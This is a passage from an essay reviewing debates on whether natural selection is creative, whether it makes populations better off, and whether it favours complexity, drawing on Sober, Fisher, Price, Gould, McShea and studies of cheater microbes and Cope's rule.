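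In a wood where birds mostly eat pale moths, selection explains why most of the moths are dark. But each dark moth is dark because it inherited dark genes. If the birds had mostly eaten dark moths instead, its parents might have died before breeding, and it would never have existed. If its parents had survived to breed, it would still have been dark. The moth would not have been pale in either case, so Sober concluded that selection does not explain why it is dark rather than pale.

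Karen Neander objected, most fully in two 1995 papers, that Sober had treated selection as a sieve and overlooked its cumulative effect. An eye takes many steps to evolve, and selection at each step affects which further steps are likely. Selection therefore helps explain how genes for eyes arose, and so why an animal that inherits them has eyes. Sober replied that explaining why an animal exists is different from explaining its traits. In the same way, a sweet tooth explains why a diner has a dessert on the table, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

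Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, rejects the test behind Sober's argument, which is that selection explains why the moth is dark only if different selection would have made that same moth pale. Birch gives the example of a traveller stuck in London because leaves are blocking the line there and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got the traveller to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone, so by Sober's test neither explains the failure to arrive, though plainly both do. Similarly, if birds kill every pale moth before it can breed, pale parents would have left no offspring, so this moth would not have been pale if its parents had been. The test would then absurdly make the parents' genes irrelevant to the moth's colour.

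Birch prefers a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which starts with the most plausible way the alternative outcome could have happened. For a particular fish to have lungs rather than gills, its ancestors would have needed different mutations and also different selection, without which those mutations would not have lasted. Selection is therefore part of the reason the fish has gills.

This argument about the test is persuasive, but it does not settle the dispute. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, asks what would make the fish with lungs the same fish as the one in front of us. A runner can sensibly say "I would have finished if I had trained" because the trained and untrained versions of the runner share a past. A fish produced by a thousand generations of different evolution shares no such past with the fish in front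 of us. Helgeson argues that Birch's side needs an account of sameness as much as Sober's does, but has not given one.

The critics' premise does not depend on which side is right. Sober's view allows selection to explain how a new trait arises and spreads in a population, which is all that building requires. Helgeson rejects the purely negative picture of selection but does not find it in Sober's reasoning.

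### The same slogan in a case for design

Stephen Iacoboni, a cancer doctor, wrote in 2023 that "Natural selection creates nothing. It only subtracts." His article was for a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. De Vries had used nearly the same words to argue for the importance of mutation, but Iacoboni uses them to argue that a designer planned every environment so that organisms would come to fit it.

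Selection, mutation and inheritance can together build what selection cannot build alone. Creationists often reply that only mutation adds new information, and that selection merely changes how common variants are. Felsenstein answers that this change matters, just as it matters to a gambler whether a bet wins 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Peck and Waxman give the more direct example of a cactus, which is a clue that the place where it grows is dry. It would not be a clue if plants of every kind survived equally well everywhere, so the cactus carries this information about its surroundings because of selection.

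Even if selection built nothing, that would not show that a designer exists. Biologists would need another explanation of why organisms fit their surroundings, and a designer would be one candidate, which would need its own evidence. Iacoboni's proposal also keeps the process it is supposed to replace, because in a cold place animals with thick fur survive and others do not, whether or not anyone designed the cold.

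### Building without a goal

Some biologists have resisted the idea that selection builds because it seems to bring purpose back into evolution. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant recalled that Morgan was never happy with natural selection for this reason, and that Sturtevant and a fellow student had to repeat their arguments "again and again". According to Beatty, Morgan's unease was closely tied to the claim that selection is creative. If selection produced the variation it acts on, useful variants would seem to arise because they were useful.

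Selection can build a trait without having a goal. Breeders who wanted long tails selected for them, but tails would lengthen in the same way if females preferred to mate with the longest-tailed males around. Neither process requires a target length. Each generation starts from what it inherits from the birds that survived and mated in the previous one, and that is enough for changes to build up.

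Currie and Turner (2023) argue in *Creativity Without Agency* that such a process can be creative, although many philosophers reserve the word for something done on purpose. Evolution combines old things into new ones, as when horses and donkeys produce mules, and it explores possibilities by mutation and selection. Sometimes it also opens up possibilities that did not exist before, as when bodies made of many cells could grow much larger than a single cell can and their cells could specialise in different tasks. Evolution does not deserve praise for this, as an inventor does for a good idea, but Currie and Turner think the word "creative" can still apply.

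The critics' second premise is false if it means that selection has no part in making anything new. They can drop it without much harm to their case against purpose, which rests on the first premise, that selection favours what works now. Cumulative selection is that same process repeated. For example, each of the five mutations that protect bacteria from cefotaxime can help as soon as it appears, and none of the first four has to occur for the sake of the fifth.

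## Does natural selection make a population better off?

The critics' third premise is that a trait can spread by outcompeting its rivals without making the population better off. "Better off" here means growing faster or being less likely to die out, not whether the animals enjoy their lives.

In the wolf example, long-legged wolves leave 2.2 surviving pups for every 2 that the others leave. That ratio, 1.1, is their relative fitness, and it is enough to predict how common long legs will become. But whether the number of wolves will grow depends on absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring per individual. If each pup counts as half an offspring for each parent, a population holds steady when its mean absolute fitness is 1.

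Suppose the deer in a valley can feed exactly 100 wolves. When one wolf in ten has long legs, long-legged wolves leave an average of about 1.09 surviving offspring each, and short-legged wolves leave 0.99. The long-legged wolves do better because they catch deer that the others would have caught. Once every wolf has long legs, they leave an average of one surviving offspring each, and the valley still has 100 wolves.

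Other traits do increase a population's size. Suppose a new antibiotic halves the number of susceptible cells in a population of a million bacteria every generation, while 100 resistant cells grow by 20% per generation. Without the resistant cells, the population would die out after about twenty generations. With them, it falls to about 1,100 after twelve generations and returns to a million after about fifty. Biologists call this recovery evolutionary rescue, and it is a clear case of selection leaving a population better off.

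In *Causes of maladaptation*, Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of maladaptation, which match the two kinds of fitness. Absolute maladaptation means leaving too few offspring to replace oneself, and relative maladaptation means doing worse than some comparison, such as the best type in the population. A herd of identical animals that is starving to death is absolutely but not relatively maladapted, and selection among its members cannot help because they do not differ.

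### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

In 1930 the English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and it can never be negative, so the theorem seemed to guarantee that mean fitness never falls. But other theorists kept finding cases where it did. For about forty years, most of them thought the theorem held only under special conditions, such as random mating and no interactions between genes.

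Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread it. Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. In a population that reproduces without sex, let Q be the share of each type and b its fitness. Mean fitness is then the sum of b × Q over all the types. From one generation to the next, both the shares and the fitnesses can change, to Q′ and b′, so the change in mean fitness has two parts:

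change in mean = Σ b(Q′ − Q) + Σ (b′ − b)Q′

The first part is the effect of the new shares, with each type's fitness held at its old value. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection, and his theorem applies only to it. The second part is the effect of changes in the fitnesses, which Fisher attributed to the environment. For sexual species, the same sum runs over alleles instead of types, and b is the average effect of each allele. The relevant variance is the additive genetic variance, which comes from the alleles' separate effects and excludes their interactions. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) also states the theorem as a partial change with the average effects held constant.

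The first part can never be negative, but the second can be, and it can be larger. Fisher's "environment" included the climate, other species, crowding and even the mix of genes in the population, because an animal's fitness may depend on which genes its neighbours carry. Selection therefore always improves a population's fit to the conditions of a moment ago, but it may also change those conditions. Price concluded that mean fitness is about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise.

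Mean absolute fitness cannot stay far from 1 for long in any case. If a population of 1,000 wolves grew by just 1 per cent a generation, there would be more than 400 billion wolves after 2,000 generations. If it shrank by 1 per cent a generation, the last wolf would be gone after about 700. Fisher knew this, and he described the balance with an equation that Price rearranges as

dM/dt = V − D − M/C.

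Here M is the population's growth rate, so M = 0 means its numbers are steady. V is the genetic variance in fitness, D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and M/C is the slowing effect of crowding, where C is a constant. When the growth rate stops changing, dM/dt = 0 and M = C(V − D). The population then grows if selection outpaces the worsening of the environment and shrinks if selection is too slow. If the two are equal, the population keeps adapting but its numbers do not change.

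Competitors are one reason the environment gets worse. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011), Fisher thought that the gain from selection is typically balanced by an equal loss, because each individual's competitors have improved too. Relative fitness can be defined as an individual's fitness divided by the population mean, so its average is always 1. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves that any gain in average relative fitness from selection must then be fully cancelled by the other part of the change.

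Biologists still disagree about how much Fisher's theorem matters. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* defends it as a sound and simple intuition, poorly explained. But most specialists now accept Price's reading, and on that reading the theorem does not guarantee that selection makes a population grow faster or last longer.

### When cheaters spread

A made-up population of microbes shows how selection can lower mean fitness. Some of the microbes, the cooperators, release an enzyme that breaks down food for everyone nearby. Making the enzyme costs a cooperator 0.1 in fitness. The others, the cheaters, use the food without making any enzyme. If p is the share of cooperators and the population is well mixed, then

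- a cooperator has fitness 0.9 + 0.5p,
- a cheater has fitness 1 + 0.5p,
- and the mean is 1 + 0.4p.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Cheater's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 1.025 | 1.02 |
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A cheater always does better than a cooperator in the same population, so the cheaters spread. But as they spread, everyone does worse, including the cheaters.

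We can calculate Fisher's two parts of the change in mean fitness for a single generation. Starting from p = 0.9, the share of cooperators in the next generation is 0.9 × 1.35 / 1.36, or about 0.8934. If cooperators still had a fitness of 1.35 and cheaters 1.45, this shift toward cheaters would raise mean fitness by 0.00066. This is Fisher's partial effect, and it equals the variance in fitness, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1², divided by the mean of 1.36 (we divide by the mean because generations here are separate steps). But fewer cooperators also make less enzyme, which lowers the fitness of both types by 0.00331. Mean fitness therefore falls by 0.00265, even though the theorem holds exactly.

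Over many generations, selection takes the mean from 1.36 toward 1.00. Suppose that accidents later kill 2 in every 102 offspring, whatever their type. Each microbe then needs 1.02 offspring to replace itself. At first the population produces more than enough, but it starts to shrink once p falls below 0.05, which takes about 60 generations. Eventually almost all its members are cheaters, and it loses about 2 per cent of them every generation. No mutation can help unless it raises fitness in some other way, because any new cooperator would do worse than the cheaters around it.

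The result depends on cooperators and cheaters mixing freely. Suppose instead that a fraction r of each microbe's neighbours are always of its own type, perhaps because daughter cells stay close together, and the rest are a random sample. A cooperator then gains 0.5r more from its neighbours than a cheater does. If r is more than 0.2, this outweighs the 0.1 loss in fitness from making the enzyme, and cooperators spread. Mean fitness rises as they spread, so the same enzyme can lead to decline or growth depending on how often microbes live next to their own type.

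### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for when adaptation drives a population to extinction. The worry that humans may destroy themselves with technology is different, because that would not require any genetic change.

The microbe example is close to the model of soil bacteria in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*. Each cell spends a share φ of its resources on enzymes that digest soil matter outside the cell, and the rest on growth. Its growth rate is (1 − φ)G − m, where G depends on how much digested food is available and m is the death rate. All the cells at a site share the same food, so a mutant with a lower φ always grows faster than its neighbours. In a large population at one isolated site, enzyme production declines step by step until the population reaches a threshold and dies out. In smaller populations, cells that make more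 enzyme occasionally take over by chance.

Theorists often use "evolutionary suicide" more narrowly, for populations that collapse suddenly on crossing a threshold. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, modelled a predator whose young eat the same food as its prey. The adults keep the prey scarce, which leaves enough food for the young. But a body that is better at one way of feeding is worse at the other, and selection may keep improving one stage of life at the expense of the other. Eventually the adults can no longer keep the prey scarce, and the prey eat so much that young predators cannot mature. The predators die out, and a few new arrivals of the same type could not re-establish the population. If the adults also eat their own young, selection settles at a safer balance between the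 two stages, and the species can survive.

Evolution can also endanger populations that need a minimum number of members. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, animals evolve different ways of choosing where to settle, which usually makes their numbers steadier. However, when individuals do badly in small populations (an Allee effect), evolution can sometimes change the swings in numbers so that the population falls too low to recover.

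Experiments with bacteria show that part of this also happens in real populations. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, and a small minority turn into tough spores that can survive starvation. The cells coordinate this by exchanging chemical signals. Some mutants barely make these signals and produce few or no spores on their own, but when mixed with normal cells, they respond to the normal cells' signals and produce more than their share of spores.

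Fiegna and Velicer published an experiment on these cheaters in 2003, and their laboratory's page *MyxoEE-2* describes the design. They mixed each of three genetically different cheaters with a cooperator, starting with 1 per cent cheaters and 99 per cent cooperators. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters coexisted with the cooperators, because their advantage depended on how common they were. In other cases the spread of cheaters made the whole population crash, after which the cheaters could die out while the cooperators survived. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, cheaters of this species have repeatedly spread quickly in laboratory experiments, sometimes leading to large crashes and even extinctions.

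One cheater in the 2003 experiment acquired a mutation that let it produce spores by itself again. The new strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, displaced the original cooperator, and its cheater ancestor could not exploit it. Selection in the same experiment therefore both damaged cooperation and produced a more robust cooperator.

The experiment supports the critics' premise, since a trait that spread within the population caused the population to collapse. It is weaker evidence that selection often drives species extinct, because the researchers supplied the cheaters and kept the cultures well mixed. Wild microbes often live beside close relatives, and a cheater surrounded by copies of itself has no cooperators to exploit. Wild species also usually consist of many separate populations, so cooperators from elsewhere can recolonise a place where cheaters have died out.

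Evidence from nature is thin. Hin and de Roos describe evolutionary suicide as common in models but little studied by empirical researchers. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists some traits that may help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A plant that can fertilise itself does not need a partner nearby, but its descendants gain less from the mixing of genes. It is hard to prove that such a trait caused a particular species to go extinct, because the population is gone by the time anyone looks, and a change in climate or a new disease may explain its disappearance equally well.

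### Arms races

The best case for improvement rests on adaptation rather than population growth. In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's book against evolutionary progress, Dawkins defined progress as a tendency for lineages to get cumulatively better adapted to their particular way of life by adding features that work together. This definition does not put humans at the top, since a bat can get better at catching moths in the dark without becoming more like a person. Dawkins thought evolution had to be progressive in this sense, because an organ as complicated as an eye can only arise through a long series of improvements.

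Selection can keep changing a species in one direction for a long time if the problem the species faces keeps getting harder. Wolves, for example, may get faster because deer do, which biologists call an arms race. A cold climate, by contrast, does not get colder because animals grow thicker fur.

Suppose wolves and deer both run at 60 kilometres an hour, a deer escapes half the time, and each extra kilometre an hour raises its chance of escape by 5 percentage points. Faster deer leave more fawns, so after many generations the average deer runs at 64 kilometres an hour and escapes 70 per cent of the time. Slow wolves now go hungry more often, so selection for speed among wolves gets stronger. Once the wolves also run at 64, the deer again escape half the time.

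Both species have made progress by Dawkins's definition. A new deer would have a 70 per cent chance of escaping an old wolf, so the improvement is real and in principle measurable. But this comparison holds the wolves fixed, and the deer has to live with the wolves of its own time. In Price's terms, selection improved the deer's fitness under earlier conditions, and then the conditions changed.

An arms race can even leave both sides worse off than before. Suppose deer and their predators both become faster, so the deer's chance of escape stays the same. If the extra muscle uses so much food that each deer raises 5 per cent fewer fawns, the deer are worse off. Similarly, a tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, but when all the trees are tall, they share the same sunlight as a forest of short trees would, and each has to build and maintain a tall trunk.

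Biologists can test how well organisms fit their surroundings by moving plants or animals between sites and checking whether the locals do better than the newcomers. Brady and colleagues report that the locals do better in about 70 per cent of such comparisons, which is good evidence that selection often improves the fit between organisms and places. They add that the true share may be lower, because researchers tend to choose sites where they expect adaptation and may not publish when they find none. Populations are also often some way from the best fit. In another analysis they cite, a population's average trait value was at least one standard deviation from the estimated best value in 64 per cent of cases.

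### The Red Queen

In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen examined how long the members of many groups of organisms had lasted in the fossil record. He found that within a group, old lineages were about as likely to go extinct in the next million years as new ones. If adaptations accumulate, one might expect old lineages to be less likely to go extinct.

If the risk of extinction is a constant λ per million years, the share of lineages that survive for t million years is e^(−λt). With a λ of 0.1, half are gone after about 7 million years, and half of the remainder are gone after another 7 million. If lineages became safer as they aged, the second halving would take longer than the first.

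Van Valen's explanation was that every species lives among others that are also evolving. An improvement in one species makes life harder for its competitors, predators or prey, which either improve too or decline. A species' traits can therefore keep improving while its odds of survival stay the same. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

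The constant risk fits this explanation but does not prove it. If volcanic eruptions and changes in sea level struck at random and killed lineages regardless of how well adapted they were, old lineages would be no safer than new ones even without arms races. A risk that does not depend on age can also vary greatly from one period to another, as it did in the mass extinctions. Jablonski points out that interactions between organisms can increase or decrease the number of species in a clade, and that we cannot easily predict this effect from what the interactions do to individuals. A predator kills individual deer, for example, but it might also keep two deer populations apart long enough for them to become separate species.

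Dawkins and Van Valen are easier to reconcile than they may seem. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins discussed the Red Queen and accepted that equipment can improve greatly with no change in how often it succeeds. Deer, for example, can become much better at running without the species becoming any safer. That is progress if the standard is the quality of the legs, but not if it is the prospects of the species. The critics' third premise is about the population's prospects, so arms races do not refute it.

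### Progress through new opportunities

The philosopher Hugh Desmond agrees that arms races do not give selection a general tendency toward progress. Adaptation is always relative to an environment, and environments change. But in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress* (2021), he argues that selection gives us a reason to expect a different kind of progress.

His argument starts from the fact that environments vary across places and times, and that organisms can make use of this variation. Migratory birds are one of his main examples. When a region has a seasonal glut of insects, the resident birds cannot multiply fast enough to eat them all. Migrants can live on the surplus without competing much with the residents. Competition at home makes such opportunities more valuable, so lineages tend to spread to take advantage of them.

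Desmond thinks these opportunities never run out, because living things keep creating more. One microbe's waste can be another's food, and the first animals were a new resource for predators. Even a loss of ability can help others, as when plants evolved to stay in one place and became easy to graze. He therefore expects life as a whole to exploit more and more of the variation in its surroundings, and he calls this "unfolding" progress. By this measure, an octopus or squid has progressed further than a clam, because it forms sharper images and detects textures and sounds that a clam does not.

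This avoids the usual objection that selection only adapts organisms to their local conditions, because coping with regular variation in those conditions is itself a local adaptation. Desmond accepts that the measure may not rank some organisms above or below each other, such as a deep-sea anglerfish and a mole, because they respond to such different things. He also acknowledges that tardigrades, tiny animals that survive harsh conditions by shutting down, are extremely widespread even though they mostly endure change instead of exploiting it.

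Desmond's argument is weakest where it infers a trend from unused opportunities. Such opportunities may always exist, but the range that life exploits will grow only if lineages enter new niches faster than others abandon them or die out. Desmond argues that this balance does not matter because each loss creates opportunities for other lineages. But after a mass extinction, those opportunities can go unused for millions of years. His argument also assumes that no obstacle to adaptation lasts forever, which he admits may be false. He leaves testing the trend against the fossil record to later work and suggests that body size might serve as a rough measure.

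If Desmond is right, evolution has a direction, but populations need not become better off. For example, the first birds to migrate to a region full of uneaten insects may multiply quickly. Their descendants will keep multiplying until they use up the surplus, and then each bird will again leave about one surviving offspring on average.

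## Has life become more complex because selection favours complexity?

Three billion years ago, the most complex living things were single cells. Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), dates the first cells with a nucleus to perhaps two billion years ago and the first well-documented animals to less than 600 million. Everyone in this debate agrees that today's most complex organisms are more complex than anything alive at the start. But bacteria are still everywhere. Gould points out that one person's gut contains more *E. coli* than there have ever been people. Any explanation has to fit both facts. Critics of the idea that evolution leads upward think that selection has no general bias toward complexity and that this history does not show one.

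### What counts as complex

McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, complains that people tell the familiar story of evolution, from single cells through worms and fish to humans, without defining complexity. Under McShea's narrow definition, a thing is more complex if it has more kinds of parts, or more kinds of interaction among them. The parts don't have to do anything useful, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Ignoring usefulness helps because biologists often don't know what a part is for. And if "complex" already meant "works well", nobody could ask whether complex animals do better than simple ones.

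Even this definition covers four kinds of complexity, because parts and interactions can each be counted at a single level or by how many levels are nested inside one another. McShea reviewed the evidence for each kind in animals, which have a good fossil record for roughly the last 540 million years.

| What is counted | Example | What the fossils show |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of part | Types of leg in aquatic arthropods | Average and maximum rose for about half the period, then levelled off |
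| Kinds of interaction | Independent ways a snail's shell can vary as it coils | Maximum rose early on |
| Levels of parts within wholes | Animals joined into colonies | Colonies became more common in sponges and less common in corals |
| Levels of control in development | How firmly fixed the basic body plan is | Consistent with a rise in arthropods as a whole, but not in trilobites |

The measures of complexity give different results because they can vary independently. A trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a person but more interactions among them, just as a balloon can be bigger than a cannonball but lighter. McShea therefore doubts that anyone could devise a useful score for overall complexity. The amount of DNA is not a good measure either, because a simple thing can have a complicated recipe, as McShea illustrates with mayonnaise.

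The number of cell types is the only measure of complexity that works for nearly all animals. In 1993 James Valentine and colleagues plotted this number for living members of old groups against the age of each group's body plan, and the maximum rose over time. McShea thinks the data are misleading. Biologists have studied the tissues of vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than those of other animals, so they have probably found more of the vertebrates' cell types. Counts from living animals also miss any ancestors that were more complex than their descendants. McShea's verdict on animals was "an emphatic agnosticism". The earlier rise in nesting, from simple cells to cells with nuclei to bodies made of many cells, is uncontroversial.

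### A random walk beside a wall

Gould explained the rise of complex life without assuming any bias toward complexity. He argued that, for reasons of chemistry, life began about as simple as a living thing can be, at a lower limit he called the "left wall". A lineage near this limit can become more complex but can hardly become simpler. If lineages are equally likely to change in either direction, a few will become much more complex, and the maximum complexity will keep rising.

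Suppose a lineage starts at the limit, position 0. At each step it moves one place up or down with equal probability, except that at 0 it can only move up. After n steps, its average distance from the limit is about √(2n/π).

| Steps | Average distance | Commonest position | One lineage in 1,000 gets at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 2 | 330 |

Between 100 and 10,000 steps, the average and the extreme both grow tenfold, while the most common position stays at 2. The share of lineages at that position shrinks from about 16 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Gould says that the bacterial peak has grown taller over time, which can also be true if the number of lineages grows. If there are a thousand lineages after 100 steps and a million after 10,000, the number at position 2 rises from about 160 to about 16,000.

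The walk's direction is random, but its individual steps need not be due to luck. Selection may have favoured jaws in the ancestors of sharks and the loss of the gut in the ancestors of tapeworms. Gould claims that such gains and losses roughly balance, because for each complex way of life there is probably a simpler one that works equally well. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* wrongly describes him as denying that complexity is a product of natural selection. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould says he knows of no way other than natural selection to build well-adapted structures.

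The forum post *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses Gould of pretending that biologists naively believed in a tendency toward progress and complexity. The charge is at best half right. McShea describes a near consensus, for most of the history of evolutionary thought, that complexity increases, and lists biologists who still had that impression in the early 1990s. But he also lists sceptics going back to George Williams in 1966, so Gould was not the first to doubt it.

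Gould also argued that if complexity is such an advantage, it is odd that life stayed almost entirely single-celled for five-sixths of its history. This is weaker evidence than the abundance of bacteria because, as he conceded, the air may have held too little oxygen for animals during most of that time.

### Telling a drift from a push

Two kinds of trend could explain why average complexity rose while some lineages stayed simple. In what McShea calls a passive trend, lineages change at random, and the average rises only because they spread away from a lower limit on complexity. In a driven trend, the average rises because most lineages are biased toward greater complexity. In 1994 McShea described three tests for telling the two apart.

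The simplest test is whether the minimum complexity in a group rises. If most lineages are being pushed upward, the simplest members should become more complex too, so a rising minimum suggests a driven trend, as long as the group is not shrinking. A stable minimum fits either a driven or a passive trend, since a weak push can leave some lineages where they started. The survival of bacteria is therefore weaker evidence for a passive trend than Gould's picture suggests. Among aquatic arthropods, the minimum number of leg types rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. The minimum number of cell types in animals stayed the same. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells, the seams between the shell's chambers became more intricate and the minimum rose slightly, but the researchers who measured them still argued on other grounds that the trend was passive.

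A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often complexity went up or down. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that an ancestor right beside the limit will probably have more complex descendants whichever kind of trend it is, so the test has to start with ancestors well above it. McShea applied this test to backbones. The vertebrae of most fish are much alike from one end to the other, whereas a mammal's differ a lot, so the backbone has become more complex among vertebrates. But increases did not outnumber decreases, which suggests a passive trend.

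The third test, the subclade test, needs no fossils. Both kinds of trend can leave a lopsided distribution, with many simple species and a long tail of complex ones, so the test uses a group of related species from far out in the tail, where the wall can't affect them. If the trend was passive, these species should be spread about evenly around their average. If it was driven, their distribution should be lopsided too, because the same push acts on them. In the cases McShea tried in 1994, this test gave the same result as the other two.

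A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, extended the subclade idea to estimate how much each contributes, and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are clam-like shellfish.

These tests cannot identify the cause of a trend. A driven trend may come from selection, but it may also come from how organisms develop, which can make some changes more likely than others. Selection can also create the wall in a passive trend, by removing any organism too simple to survive. The evidence on complexity covers only a handful of groups. McShea warns that researchers mostly studied groups in which they expected a trend, and often measured one part of the body and assumed, without testing, that the rest changed with it. The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated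 a general push toward complexity in animals, but nobody has ruled one out either.

### Body size, the best-measured case

Body size is much easier to measure than complexity. Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, is the idea that animal lineages tend to evolve larger bodies.

The largest test so far is *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015), which compiled the body sizes of 17,208 genera (groups of closely related species) from the past 542 million years. According to Stanford Bio-X, the sample covers nearly three-quarters of all marine genera in the fossil record. Over that period, average body volume rose 150-fold, the maximum rose more than 100,000-fold, and the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten.

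The nearly fixed minimum and steeply rising maximum resemble what Gould's wall would produce. To test that explanation, the team simulated 540 million years of branching and extinction about 10,000 times. The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better* describes the three versions they compared: pure drift, drift with a lower limit, and a process that favours larger size. Jonathan Payne, who led the research, told the newspaper that drift could not produce the pattern in the data.

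But most of the increase came from classes of animals that were already large and produced more genera than the others, not from lineages growing. Suppose a sea contains ten genera of animals with a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and ten with a volume of 100. The average is about 50. If the large animals diversify into 100 genera while the small ones stay at ten, the average rises to 91, though no lineage has changed size. This is neither a passive trend nor a driven one as defined above. The large classes may also have succeeded because of some other advantage they shared, rather than their size. *Respiratory medium and circulatory anatomy constrain size evolution in marine macrofauna*, a later paper by Heim, Bakshi and colleagues, still described the causes of the trend as unknown.

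Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020) object in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* that the team's study leaves out the smallest animals, many of which live between grains of sand and leave few fossils. The smallest known gastrotrich, a microscopic worm-like animal, has a volume of less than a hundred-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. This is close to the minimum the team's drift models predicted for the present, and well below the minimum in the model that favoured larger size. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell think including such animals would have changed the team's conclusions.

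Their point about the minimum is strong, and it weakens the case that the data exclude drift. The increase in the average is harder to dismiss. Suppose half of all genera had always been tiny and had never changed. On a logarithmic scale, which suits sizes that differ so much, the 150-fold increase would shrink to about twelvefold (the square root of 150), but it would still be an increase. Adding today's tiny animals without their lost Cambrian counterparts would bias the comparison against finding an increase.

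Cope's rule also has many exceptions. Live Science's *Shrimpy Sharks to Great Whites* reports that four of the five main groups in the marine study grew larger, while arthropods shrank. Horses, long a classic example of the rule, weighed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for their first 35 million years. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Filter-feeding whales changed in size as if at random for 30 million years and became giants only in the last five million or so.

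Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann (2024), in *Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse*, list studies that support the rule, which says that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies over time, in dinosaurs, marine mammals and North American fossil mammals, and others that fail to find it in insects, turtles and some freshwater fish. In their model, species eat and compete with one another, and each species' size evolves by selection. When only relative size matters and extinction is unlikely, species get bigger. When extinction is more likely, the largest predators keep dying out, and smaller species evolve larger bodies and replace them. When species also compete strongly for the same niche, large species keep splitting into new ones that evolve toward smaller size. The same kind of selection can therefore push size up or down, depending on the other species present.

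No comparable data exist for complexity, as Payne told the Christian Science Monitor. Confident statements about complexity go beyond the evidence, since even the best-measured trend in the history of animals is hard to interpret.

### Three arguments for an upward bias

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that complexity and diversity tend to increase whenever there is heredity and variation, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law, and they use "complexity" to mean only how much the parts of an organism differ.

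If an animal has two identical vertebrae, and each gets longer or shorter by one unit per generation, at random and independently, they will tend to become different without any selection for difference. The difference in their lengths starts at zero and cannot go below it, so it behaves like Gould's walk with two steps per generation. After 100 generations, the formula gives an average difference of about 11 units.

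If the law is right, complexity could tend to increase on its own, whether or not it is useful. But random change alone would not make the two vertebrae better at two different jobs, so the law cannot explain an eye. The law is also hard to test on real lineages, because selection may cancel the tendency. McShea's own comparison of backbones found no upward bias. Either selection kept the vertebrae alike, which is plausible since a backbone has to work as a unit, or the tendency was too weak to detect.

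A second argument comes from what John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the major transitions. In several of these, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole. Simple cells merged into cells with nuclei, these cells joined to form animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies in which most members do not breed. The parts may then lose the ability to live alone, which makes the change difficult to reverse. Rare steps that mostly increase complexity and are seldom reversed would produce a driven trend, even if complexity has no tendency to rise between them.

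McShea objects that the full list of transitions follows no single standard, because it also includes the origins of sex and human language, which do not add a level of nesting as the merging of cells does. McShea suspects that such lists are really united by closeness to human beings. This is a fair objection to the list as a whole, but it does not affect the steps that did add a level. Those steps can occasionally be undone, though. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell point to cancers that spread between animals in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. The cancer cells descend from an animal's body but now live and evolve as a separate lineage, with no embryo and no organs.

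The most ambitious proposal is the law of increasing functional information, which Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues published in 2023 and meant to cover minerals and stars as well as life. Functional information measures how rare it is for something to perform a function at least as well as a given level:

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that reach that level. For example, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, RNA molecules ten letters long. If 1,024 of them stick to some target at least moderately well, then F is 1/1,024 and moderate sticking has 10 bits of functional information. If only one molecule sticks extremely well, extreme sticking has 20 bits. The proposed law is that functional information increases when many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function.

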